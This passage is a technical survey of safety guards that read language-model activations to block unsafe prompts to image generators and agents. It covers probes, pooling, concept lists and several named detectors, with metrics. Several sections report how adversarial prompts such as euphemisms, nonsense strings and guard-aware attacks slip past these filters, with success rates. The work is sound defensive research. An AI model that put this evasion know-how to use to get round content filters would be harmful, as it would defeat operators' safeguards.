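# Using a language model's internal representations to guard a different generative system

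## How one model's activations can guard another system

A guard is the component of an AI system that decides whether a request, output or action may go ahead. The simplest guards work on material that a person could also inspect, such as the words of a prompt or a finished picture. Others work on activations, the numbers a neural network computes inside its layers while it processes an input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation-based guards for Gemini, Google's language model. In that system, the model that answers the user also supplies the activations.

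A guard can use one language model's activations to determine whether a different system may proceed. That system may be a generator (a model that produces images, video or text) or an agent that uses tools. Image generators are the clearest example because many already contain a language model.

### From prompt to picture

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the three parts of Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba. A text encoder turns a prompt, such as "a red fox asleep in the snow", into vectors that steer the image. The encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a language model of 7 billion parameters that also accepts pictures. A denoiser of 20 billion parameters starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by these vectors. The picture exists only as a latent, a compressed grid of numbers, until a decoder expands it into pixels. The compression factor is eight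 in each direction, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels corresponds to a latent of 128 by 128 positions with 16 numbers at each.

The prompt is the earliest thing a guard can check, and it may exist in two versions. Some generators have a prompt enhancer, a separate language model that rewrites a short request into a detailed one before the encoder receives it; the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one. Given a request for a picture of a fox, an enhancer might add a pine forest and evening light. A guard can check the user's words before the enhancer runs, or check the rewritten prompt that will steer the picture.

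The text encoder represents the prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a small classifier to the same vectors that go on to condition the denoiser. The system can therefore refuse a prompt before denoising begins, but there is no picture to check yet, and the same prompt yields different pictures from different starting noise.

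A guard can also look in two other places during denoising. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use the denoiser's own activations. Their method builds on classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. Subtracting one set of activations from the other isolates the change that the prompt makes. Li and colleagues reduce each channel of this difference to its mean and its root mean square (a measure of its typical size), and they collect these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A linear classifier then makes a single decision from them, and a refusal stops generation before the remaining 35 steps.

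The alternative is to estimate the finished latent before it is finished. The generators in *InGuard* learn from mixtures of pure noise x₀ and a clean latent x₁:

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean).

The denoiser's task is to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. Rearranging gives an estimate of the clean latent from any intermediate point:

x₁ = x_t + (1 − t)·v.

We can check the formula with a single latent number whose noise is −1 and whose clean value is 2. At t = 0.4 the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is 3, so the formula returns 0.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, the clean value. A real denoiser only predicts v, so the estimate is approximate. It takes almost no extra computation because the denoiser has to compute v anyway. In *InGuard*, a classifier examines this estimate roughly halfway through denoising.

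The decoded image is the last stage a guard can check. A guard here can judge the actual picture, but only after the system has done all the computation to make it.

### Activations, pooling and probes

A language model is a stack of layers, and every layer computes a vector for every token. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers, according to *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), a study of Qwen-Image's editing version. If the fox prompt makes seven tokens, the encoder computes 28 × 7 = 196 vectors for it, each several thousand numbers long. The denoiser receives only the seven vectors from the last layer, but a guard can use any of the 196.

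Methods differ in which layer they use. Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) try the candidates and keep the layer that does best on validation data. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, describes probes that join the vectors of several layers end to end.

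Prompts differ in length, but a simple classifier needs an input of fixed size. Pooling solves this by turning many token vectors into one. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector. In a model where each token can draw only on the tokens before it, the final position is the only one with access to the whole text. Mean pooling averages instead:

h = (m₁h₁ + … + m_L h_L) / (m₁ + … + m_L),

where h₁ to h_L are the token vectors and each m is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. The weakness of an average is easy to see. One alarming token in a text of a thousand contributes a thousandth of the result. For long inputs, Kramár and colleagues therefore also design probes that score the tokens separately and keep the highest score.

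Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For a = (2, 1) and b = (0.5, 1.5), the dot product is 2.5 and the product of the lengths is about 3.54, so the cosine is about 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to choose a layer. It computes the average similarity between sentences and their translations, then subtracts the average similarity between sentences that do not match. It chooses the layer where the difference is largest, because the activations there depend most on meaning and least on language, which a multilingual guard needs.

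The guard's actual decision usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. The linear probe is the basic form:

s = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the pooled activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and s is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose training has produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, and a prompt has h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 3 − 1 = 2, adding b gives 1, and s = sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.73. A second prompt with h = (0.5, 1.5) gives −1.75 before the sigmoid and a score of about 0.15. The guard flags the first prompt and passes the second if the threshold is 0.5, but passes both if it is 0.8.

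Doubling the first vector to (4, 2) doesn't change its direction, so its cosine similarity to any other vector stays the same, but the probe's score rises to 0.95. Probes are sensitive to scale, which matters when applying one to a different model.

Real probes differ from this example mainly in size. Their weights are fitted to labelled examples, and a few hundred can be enough. Li and colleagues fit each of their detectors on 144 examples of an unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones. Some guards replace the linear formula with a small neural network, such as the prompt classifier in *InGuard*, which has 5.8 to 15.8 million parameters depending on the generator.

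### Whose activations, and at what cost

A shared-encoder guard reads activations from the same text encoder that steers the generator. Whoever runs the guard needs access to those activations, which in practice means hosting the generator or having its weights. The guard needs no extra forward pass (one run of an input through a network) because the encoder already has to process the prompt. The guard adds only a small classifier. Cunningham and colleagues save computation the same way in a chatbot, where the probe reuses what the model computes while writing its answer.

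A separate-model guard reads the activations of a model that the guarded system does not use, so it does not need access to the generator's internals. A company that buys pictures through another firm's interface cannot see the encoder or the latents, but it can run the prompt through its own copy of an open language model and apply a probe to the activations. This adds one forward pass per request. Jiao and Anderson build a guard for agents this way. An unmodified language model processes the agent's trajectory (its instructions, tool descriptions, tool calls and tool results) in a single pass, and a classifier scores the activations.

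*OMNIGUARD* shows that whether a guard needs a separate model depends on the deployment as much as on the method. Its classifier needs no extra forward pass when it uses activations from the model that is also producing the answer. If the same classifier guarded an unrelated image generator, a separate model would have to supply the activations, which would require an extra pass.

A transferred detector is a probe or safety direction built in one model and applied to the activations of another. A safety direction is a vector that points from unsafe inputs toward matching safe ones. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) compute this vector in a language model by averaging the activation differences between paired safe and unsafe prompts. They then transfer it to an image generator's text encoder. Because the two activation spaces may differ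 in dimension, axes and scale, they run the same harmless prompts through both models and fit a map from one space to the other. Fitting the map requires access to both models, but only the receiving model has to run afterward. If that model is the generator's own encoder, no extra pass is needed. Poppi and colleagues add the transferred vector to the encoder's activations to steer the image. A guard could use the same vector for detection by measuring how far a prompt's activation lies along it.

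All three differ from the more familiar guard model, a language model that reads text and writes a verdict. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one that answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names a category of harm. A variant for live monitoring uses a classification head instead of a written answer. A guard that writes its verdict works only with text, so it doesn't need access to any model's activations, but it must process the input and then run again for each token of its answer. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Safety From Within* that such guards rely on the last layer alone, whereas a probe can use any layer.

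| Guard | Activations it needs | Extra forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-encoder guard | The generator's text encoder | None |
| Separate-model guard | The guard's own language model | One |
| Transferred detector | Both models during fitting, then only the receiving model | None if the receiving model already runs in the guarded system, otherwise one |
| Guard that writes a verdict | None | One for the input, then one per further token of the verdict |

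Kramár and colleagues warn that checking every chatbot exchange with a second, comparably capable model could double the cost. In an image generator such as Qwen-Image, one more pass through a 7-billion-parameter language model adds only modestly to the computation, because the denoiser is nearly three times the size of the text encoder and runs again at every step. Access to activations will often be a harder constraint than the extra computation.

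### Which language model sits inside the generator

The generator's age and design determine whether a shared-encoder guard has a capable model to read. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that among older generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 took their text vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, while Imagen used T5, a text-only model trained to fill in missing spans. Many generators from 2025 and 2026 instead use a general-purpose language model. *Z-Image* (2025), for example, uses the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 partly because it handles both Chinese and English.

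| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Early Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 | CLIP |
| Imagen | T5 |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5-XXL |
| Wan2.2 (video) | UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 |
| Z-Image | Qwen3-4B |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL |

A guard and a generator may use unrelated language models or share one, sometimes by coincidence. For example, Jiao and Anderson build one version of their agent guard on Qwen3-4B, which is also Z-Image's text encoder.

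The same model can produce different activations for the same prompt, depending on the text around it. Qwen-Image wraps every prompt in a fixed instruction to describe the image in detail, and this instruction affects the activations of the prompt's tokens. A guard that runs the same weights with a different wrapper gets different vectors, and a probe trained on one set may not work on the other. Even a guard inside the pipeline can read activations the denoiser never receives, if it uses a middle layer while the denoiser gets the last.

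The gap can be wider when the two models are unrelated. CLIP reads only 77 tokens, so a separate-model guard for a generator that relies only on CLIP might flag a phrase past that limit, even though the phrase has no effect on the image. This would be a mild case of concept mismatch, a difference between what the guard recognises in an input and how the guarded system interprets it.

### Measuring a guard

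Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes an AUROC of 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the harmful class and one for the harmless class. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of the inputs assigned to a class that belong there.

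Unlike AUROC, the other three metrics require a threshold. A guard can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall has to be judged alongside false alarms. Li and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%, which allows each guard at most 15 mistaken refusals on their 300 harmless test prompts.

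## Building a safety checker on an image generator's encoder

### The 2022 filter on finished pictures

Stable Diffusion's software in 2022 included a filter for finished pictures. The filter used CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images and places the vectors from both in a common space. Boykis (2022) explains the steps. The image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector, and the filter computes the cosine similarity between this vector and 17 stored ones that stand for sensitive concepts. If any similarity is too high, the user gets a black square. In Hugging Face's *safety checker*, the code for this filter, each concept has its own threshold, so the filter blocks a picture if

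cos(image, concept k) > threshold k for any concept k.

The code also holds a second list, of "special care" concepts, and a match with one of those lowers the other thresholds by 0.01.

This design needs no training of its own, because CLIP is already trained and the rest is a list of vectors and thresholds. But it blocks some harmless images and lets harmful ones through. Boykis looked into the filter because it had blacked out a picture of dolphins. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93.6% of a set of adversarial prompts for violence and other non-sexual harm got past it. Like any check on the finished picture, it also runs too late to save computation.

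Later designs moved the check to the prompt's vectors, partly because of adversarial prompts, which are altered to pass a filter while still making the generator draw unsafe content. Some swap explicit words for euphemisms. Others look like nonsense, but the text encoder maps them close to an explicit request. A word filter finds nothing to match in the nonsense, whereas a guard on the text encoder checks the same vectors that cause the generator to draw unsafe content.

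### Latent Guard: a concept list for prompts

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) keep the idea of a concept list but apply it to the prompt. They do this for flexibility, because a classifier needs retraining for every new concept, such as the name of a newly elected president.

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious method, which is to compare CLIP's representation of the prompt with its representation of each concept. It got an AUROC of 0.70 on prompts that name the concept outright and 0.50, which is chance, on adversarial ones. Most words in a prompt have nothing to do with the concept, and they obscure the ones that do.

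Latent Guard therefore adds a small trainable layer on top of the frozen text encoder. The layer takes the token vectors of the prompt and of one concept, and it weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to that concept. For one attention head, the calculation is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), h = AV.

Q is a linear transformation of the concept's vectors, K and V are linear transformations of the prompt's vectors, and d is their width. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", training should put most of the weight in A on "murdered". The layer combines 16 such heads into a single vector for the prompt, and a separate transformation produces the concept's own vector. Because the weights depend on the concept, a list of 578 concepts produces 578 different vectors for the same prompt.

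Training is contrastive, meaning that it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart. Each concept's match is an unsafe prompt that contains it. The non-matches are unsafe prompts about other concepts, a safe rewrite of the matching prompt, and the safe rewrites of the others. In its usual form, the loss for one concept is

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/T) / (e^(s⁺/T) + Σ e^(s⁻/T)) ],

where s⁺ is the concept's similarity to its match, each s⁻ is its similarity to a non-match, and T is a constant. The loss approaches zero only when the match is far more similar than everything else.

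When Liu and colleagues left out the safe rewrites, AUROC on prompts with synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, presumably because nothing then taught the layer to ignore the rest of the sentence.

At run time, the guard passes a prompt only if

1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list,

where h_c is the concept's vector, h_p,c is the prompt's vector for that concept, and γ is a threshold. To add a concept, the operator runs its name through the encoder and the trained layer once and stores the result. To remove one, the operator deletes its vector.

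The training data are synthetic. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote unsafe prompts around each concept, then made a safe version of each prompt by removing the concept and keeping the rest, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The dataset, CoPro, has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 of the concepts, with 32,528 unsafe prompts and as many safe ones, and kept the other 145 for testing.

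Latent Guard correctly classified 86.8% of prompts that name a concept, compared with 80.5% for a plain search for the listed words. When synonyms replaced the concepts, the word search fell to 54.9%, close to guessing on a test set that is half unsafe, while Latent Guard scored 82.8%. It scored 82.9% on adversarial versions, which an existing attack had tuned to resemble the originals inside the encoder. Its accuracy on the 145 unseen concepts was within about a point of these figures.

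A 7-billion-parameter language model, which judged the prompts without a list, did better than Latent Guard on the adversarial set, at 86.7%. But it took 0.38 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard adds only about a millisecond to the text encoding. The attack targeted the encoder and ignored the added layer, so the adversarial figures apply to attackers who don't know about the guard.

### HiddenGuard: directions inside the encoder

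Latent Guard starts from the encoder's final output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue against this choice in *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics* ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work"). When they plotted more than 35,000 prompts, harmful and harmless ones overlapped in the final embeddings but separated clearly in the outputs of some attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that pass information between tokens. Some heads were better at detecting violence and others at detecting hate or sexual content.

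Their system, HiddenGuard, combines all the heads. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144. For each head, HiddenGuard takes the output at the end-of-prompt token and fits a direction by linear discriminant analysis:

u = S⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe).

The two μ are the average outputs for unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures how widely the outputs in each class scatter around their average. Suppose the averages differ by 2 along each of two axes, with a scatter of 1 along the first and 4 along the second. Then u = (2, 0.5), so the noisier axis gets a quarter of the other's weight. Each direction runs from safe to unsafe, the reverse of a safety direction. The guard projects each head's output onto its direction, averages the 144 results and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

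The unsafe prompts came from several public collections and from three published attack methods, SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. The harmless ones were captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, excluding any with a sensitive word. Wang and colleagues fitted the directions on 5,000 prompts and tested on the rest. Recall was 96.6% with a false alarm rate of 0.85%. On T5, the other common encoder of that period, recall was 95.4% with a false alarm rate of 1.03%. With only ten training prompts, recall was 89.7% and the false alarm rate was 2.8%.

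HiddenGuard caught 98.9% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, 98.0% of the SneakyPrompt prompts and 100% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts. A version trained without adversarial prompts still caught 97.1%, 95.2% and 100%, respectively. The fitted directions therefore seem to capture something that explicit and disguised requests have in common.

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks designed with the guard in place, using 100 target requests and human judges to decide whether each attack succeeded. An attacker who could only submit prompts and see the results succeeded on 46% of targets against a simple word filter and on none against HiddenGuard. An attacker with a copy of the encoder and full knowledge of the guard succeeded on 75% against the word filter and 28% against HiddenGuard. Adding 25 of the successful prompts to the training data, with extra weight, lowered the 28% rate to 6%.

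The same study reports weaker results for Latent Guard, with a recall of 50.2% at a false alarm rate of 14.0%. It caught 97.2% of abusive prompts collected from the forum 4chan but only 24.3% of the SneakyPrompt prompts. A concept list would produce this gap if the 4chan prompts mostly used concepts on the list and the SneakyPrompt prompts did not.

### GuardT2I: turning the vectors back into words

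A score from 144 directions does little to help an operator explain a refusal, although HiddenGuard can highlight the tokens that contributed most. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes the explanation part of the detector. It trains a language model to turn the text encoder's vectors back into a sentence, then checks that sentence.

The language model has extra attention layers that take in the encoder's output e. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on captions from LAION-COCO, a large web dataset, with the loss

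L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), e),

where y_t is the caption's word or word piece at position t. The model thus learns to predict each part of the caption from the earlier parts and the encoder's vectors. The captions include unsafe ones, because the model needs the vocabulary to describe unsafe content. Training requires no safety labels and no adversarial prompts.

GuardT2I should reconstruct a harmless prompt roughly as the user wrote it, and a nonsense string that the encoder places near an explicit request as that request. It first searches the reconstruction for words on an editable list. It then compares the reconstruction with the original prompt and treats low similarity as a sign of disguise, even if no listed word appears. Both checks run while the denoiser is running, so harmless requests don't have to wait and the guard can stop a harmful one early.

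Yang and colleagues report that GuardT2I achieved an average AUROC of 96.8% across six collections of adversarial prompts. Its lowest score was 92.6%, on I2P, which contains prompts that real users wrote, and its highest was 99.9%, on Ring-A-Bell. OpenAI's moderation service, which works from the text alone, scored 73.0% on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 98.9% for GuardT2I. On SneakyPrompt, the service scored slightly higher than GuardT2I, at 98.5% compared with 97.9%.

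GuardT2I's high AUROC doesn't determine its recall or false alarm rate at a particular threshold, and two later tests got very different results. Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 71.0% at a false alarm rate of 7.8%. Qi and colleagues found that GuardT2I rejected 47.7% of captions from COCO and 72.8% from Conceptual Captions. Both groups used COCO captions as harmless prompts, so different thresholds probably explain most of the gap. No public service could use a guard that rejects about half of the descriptions of everyday photographs it receives, so anyone who adopts GuardT2I needs to set the threshold on their own harmless traffic first.

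### SafeGuider: one token and a safer embedding

Qi and colleagues use only the end-of-prompt token from the encoder's final output. They compared its vectors for harmless captions, euphemistic prompts and nonsense strings using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between groups. The distance from the harmless captions was 0.993 for the nonsense strings and 0.496 for the euphemisms. Nonsense attacks are therefore easier to detect inside the encoder than euphemisms, although they are harder for a word filter to catch.

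SafeGuider's detector is a three-layer network that turns the token's 768 numbers into a safety score p between 0 and 1. The dataset has 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 euphemistic prompts and 2,000 nonsense strings, and about 80% of it went into training. The loss averages the two classes separately,

L = −mean_safe[log p] − mean_unsafe[log(1 − p)],

so a larger class doesn't count for more. A prompt with a score above 0.5 goes straight to the generator.

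For filters that either pass or block a prompt, Qi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of harmful prompts that the filter passes, whether or not the resulting image is unsafe. This equals 100% minus recall. The table gives this rate for sexual prompts and the false alarm rate on COCO captions.

| Guard | I2P prompts passed | SneakyPrompt passed | MMA-Diffusion passed | Harmless captions flagged |
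|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Stable Diffusion filter | 40.3% | 35.5% | 53.1% | 0.6% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 6.5% | 17.7% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.15% |

SafeGuider was trained on other prompts from MMA-Diffusion but on none from I2P or SneakyPrompt, so the first two columns are the better test of how well it generalises.

When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it looks for a safer embedding to generate the image from instead of refusing. It first removes each token in turn and records how much the safety score changes. It then searches through combinations of tokens to drop, keeping the six best candidates at each of up to 25 stages. A candidate is acceptable if its safety score is at least 0.8 and its end-of-prompt vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original prompt's.

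The search gives users a picture instead of a refusal, but some of these pictures are still unsafe. On the sexual prompts from I2P, it removed 83.3% of the nudity that an image classifier had detected without a guard. The detector alone would have blocked 94.5% of the same prompts. The first figure measures detected nudity and the second measures prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a service that can't tolerate unsafe pictures would do better to refuse. The search also raised the average time per prompt from 65 to 77 seconds on the test machine.

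Qi and colleagues also tested attackers with full knowledge of the guard. They measured success as the share of prompts that passed the guard multiplied by the share of those that produced an unsafe picture. This rate never exceeded 1.84%, compared with 0.46% for attackers who hadn't adapted. When the attack focused only on evasion, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13.3% of those produced an unsafe picture. Qi and colleagues explain that the attacker's two aims conflict, because the prompt's vector has to move away from the unsafe region to pass the guard, and the same vector steers the picture.

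This is the best argument for putting a guard on the generator's own encoder, but it doesn't guarantee that the guard will block every attack. The 28% success rate against HiddenGuard came from an extension of the same published attack, MMA-Diffusion, on the same generator. The two studies extended the attack differently, so their rates can't be used to rank the guards. A guard reduces the prompt to a single score, which may leave out information the denoiser uses. Attackers can exploit that difference even when the guard and the denoiser start from the same vectors.

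The low false alarm rates of HiddenGuard and SafeGuider also need a caveat, because a detector could separate their harmless prompts from the harmful ones partly by style. The harmless prompts are captions, such as "A lady flying a kite during the day in a park". Many of the harmful prompts in I2P come from users of image generators and are full of phrases such as "digital painting" and "sharp focus", along with artists' names. A fair test would include harmless prompts written by the same users in the same style, but neither study reports a false alarm rate on such prompts.

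### InGuard: graded labels from a current encoder

*InGuard*, from September 2026, avoids much of this problem through its data. To produce both the harmful and the harmless prompts, a vision-language model looked at real images and wrote a prompt for each in English and Chinese. Some of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to being harmful. For example, a prompt for "a round blue robot animal without ears" should pass, although the cartoon character Doraemon is on the list of protected characters.

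The prompt classifier averages the encoder's final token vectors with the masked mean described earlier, or with a plain mean if the generator supplies no mask. The average goes into a small network with shared first layers and three output heads. Two heads grade the prompt from 0 to 5, one for pornography and the other for violence and gore. The third assigns a protected-character category, numbered 0 to 7.

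Grades let the guard choose among several responses. At level 5 for pornography, which covers explicit acts and full nudity, the system refuses the prompt. At levels 3 and 4, which start with lingerie and strongly suggestive poses, it edits the embedding and tries to generate a safe image. Levels 0 to 2 pass this check unless another head flags the prompt. A later check during denoising covers whatever gets through. A binary classifier would need a second threshold on its score to do the same, and that score measures confidence, not severity.

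The gore scale is less convincing. Level 1 is violent action without described harm, and level 2 is violence with injury but no blood. Level 3 is a tense or dark atmosphere, or dangerous objects without any harmful action, so the levels don't rise steadily with severity, yet the guard applies a threshold to them. At the standard threshold of 2, a gloomy kitchen with a knife on the table counts as a gore risk, but a fist fight with no described harm doesn't. For two of the five generators, Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U, 2 is also the level for outright refusal, so the kitchen prompt would never reach the denoiser. An operator who copies this design should first put the levels in order of severity.

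The next table compares the classifier on each generator's encoder with two classifiers on separate, smaller encoders, mE5 and mBERT. Accuracy here is the share of prompts assigned exactly the right grade or category. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that reach the standard thresholds.

| Encoder | Generator that uses it | Pornography | Gore | Characters | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
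| mBERT | None | 89.2% | 92.6% | 96.1% | 13.1% |
| mE5 | None | 90.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Z-Image-Turbo | 93.0% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen-Image-2512 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 4.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | InternVL-U | 93.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 3.8% |

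The generators' encoders make between a quarter and a third fewer errors than mE5 on pornographic content. With 10,000 test prompts, the sampling error on each accuracy is only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the improvement is real, though its cause is less clear.

### A shared encoder or a stronger one?

The larger size of the Qwen encoders could account for the whole improvement over mE5, so the comparison doesn't establish that a guard works better when it shares the generator's encoder. mE5 has 278 million parameters, while the Qwen encoders have between 4 and 8 billion, which is 14 to 29 times as many, and larger language models usually represent text better. The classifiers on top also differ in size, with about 4 million parameters for mE5 and 5.8 to 15.8 million for the others.

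The accuracy figures couldn't show a benefit from sharing an encoder with the generator even if there were one, because each prompt's correct grade depends only on its text and is the same for all five generators. If an engineer used the classifier on Qwen3-8B, FLUX.2-klein's encoder, as a separate-model guard for Z-Image, its accuracy on the test prompts would still be 93.8%, higher than the 93.0% of the classifier on Z-Image's own encoder. The generator affects the scores in the table only through its choice of encoder and the way it wraps prompts.

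The labels may also favour some encoders. Qwen3.7-Plus, a model from the same family as most of the generators' encoders, graded both the prompts and the images. Related models could share biases that mE5 lacks. A manual audit of about 1,000 labelled images found more than 98% of the labels correct, but it didn't directly cover the prompt grades in the table.

*InGuard* also reports the share of requests with a safe picture that the prompt classifier had flagged. This measurement comes closer to the question because it depends on what the generators drew. If sharing an encoder helped a guard anticipate the picture, the share should be clearly lower for the shared-encoder classifiers. On Z-Image-Turbo it was 39.3%, against 39.1% for mE5. On the other four generators it was lower than for mE5, but by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The high rates are to be expected, since a generator often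 fails to draw what a risky prompt asks for.

Recall was 1.0 to 2.8 points higher with the shared encoder, but a stronger encoder would also raise recall, whether or not it was shared. The results are also only a weak test of sharing because the classifiers learned to predict grades for prompts, not the contents of pictures.

A proper experiment would vary the two factors separately. Take two generators, such as Z-Image-Turbo with Qwen3-4B and FLUX.2-klein with Qwen3-8B. Train the same small classifier on each encoder to predict whether each generator will draw an unsafe picture, which makes four combinations. Let a₁₁ be the accuracy with the first encoder and the first generator, a₁₂ the accuracy with the first encoder and the second generator, and so on. The benefit of sharing is then

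(a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁) / 2.

With invented accuracies of a₁₁ = 90%, a₁₂ = 87%, a₂₁ = 89% and a₂₂ = 92%, sharing the generator's encoder would add 3 percentage points on average. The second encoder would be 2 points more accurate than the first, averaged over both generators. If sharing makes no difference, the gain from sharing will be close to zero however strong the encoders are.

The classifiers would need the same size, the same pooling and the same training prompts. Each prompt should produce several pictures from different starting noise, because a single picture is weak evidence of how often the generator will draw something unsafe. A judge from outside the Qwen family should label at least some of the pictures. A rough version would take very little work, because *InGuard* describes five classifiers and, for the same 10,000 prompts, a picture from each of five generators. Its developers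 could score every classifier against every generator without further training.

The experiment should report results on adversarial prompts separately, because the theoretical case for sharing the generator's encoder is strongest there. An attack tuned to one encoder may produce text that another encoder can't interpret, however capable it is. The results for Latent Guard, HiddenGuard and SafeGuider fit this idea but don't establish it, because none of those studies trained an equally large separate encoder on the same prompts.

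A guard that reuses the image generator's encoder saves a forward pass. If that encoder is an old CLIP model, though, running a modern language model instead may well be worth the added computation.

### An editable list or a trained classifier?

With any encoder, the operator must choose between comparing prompt vectors with a list of concepts and training a classifier on labelled prompts. In the most direct comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture, encoder and prompts as Latent Guard, which uses a concept list, and tested both on two outside collections. Latent Guard was right 79.4% and 70.1% of the time, and the classifier 73.7% and 65.4%. They tuned Latent Guard's threshold on each collection, which may have raised its scores.

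The advantage depends on a complete list of concepts. Accuracy on the same two collections dropped to 60.0% and 62.9% with a random half of the concepts, and to 54.8% and 56.1% with a tenth of them. Latent Guard's recall of 50.2% in the test by Wang and colleagues is also consistent with an incomplete list. HiddenGuard had a recall of 96.6% in that test, but it was helped by training on prompts from the same collections.

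A long list has its own cost in false alarms, since each concept is another chance to block a harmless prompt. If every concept wrongly matched one harmless prompt in 10,000, and these errors were independent, a list of 578 concepts would flag

1 − 0.9999⁵⁷⁸ ≈ 5.6%

of harmless prompts. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an operator should still measure false alarms again after every large addition. Latent Guard has a single threshold for all its concepts. Separate thresholds, as in the 2022 filter, would help with concepts that match too easily, but each would need test prompts of its own.

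A classifier suits broad, stable categories such as nudity or gore, because they can't be fully listed by name, they vary by degree, and an operator can collect thousands of examples. A list works better for individual names because it can be updated quickly. An operator using Latent Guard can block a character the same day a rights holder objects to it. InGuard's character head has fixed outputs covering five protected characters, so adding a sixth would require new labels and retraining. The two methods can use the same encoder pass, and it makes sense for most image services to use a classifier for the permanent categories and a short list for urgent additions. When a name has been on the list long enough to supply training examples, it can move into the classifier.

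## Building a guard from a separate language model

Building a guard from a separate model takes five steps: choosing the model, choosing a layer, pooling the token activations, training the classifier, and testing it on languages and kinds of input that weren't in its training data. OMNIGUARD, by Verma and colleagues, is a good example, even though it normally reuses the answering model's activations. Using a separate model changes how much computation the guard needs and what happens when the guard's model represents a prompt poorly.

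### Choosing the model

For text, OMNIGUARD uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. Verma and colleagues don't compare it with smaller models, but other results suggest that a far smaller one would be enough. Jiao and colleagues built a similar guard, SIREN, on four models. Its macro-F1, averaged over seven test sets, was 85.6% with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.7% with 1 billion, 86.7% with 4 billion and 86.3% with 8 billion. Qwen3Guard-4B, which generates its verdict as text, scored 83.4%, but SIREN had an advantage over it because SIREN learned from the training portions of the same seven datasets.

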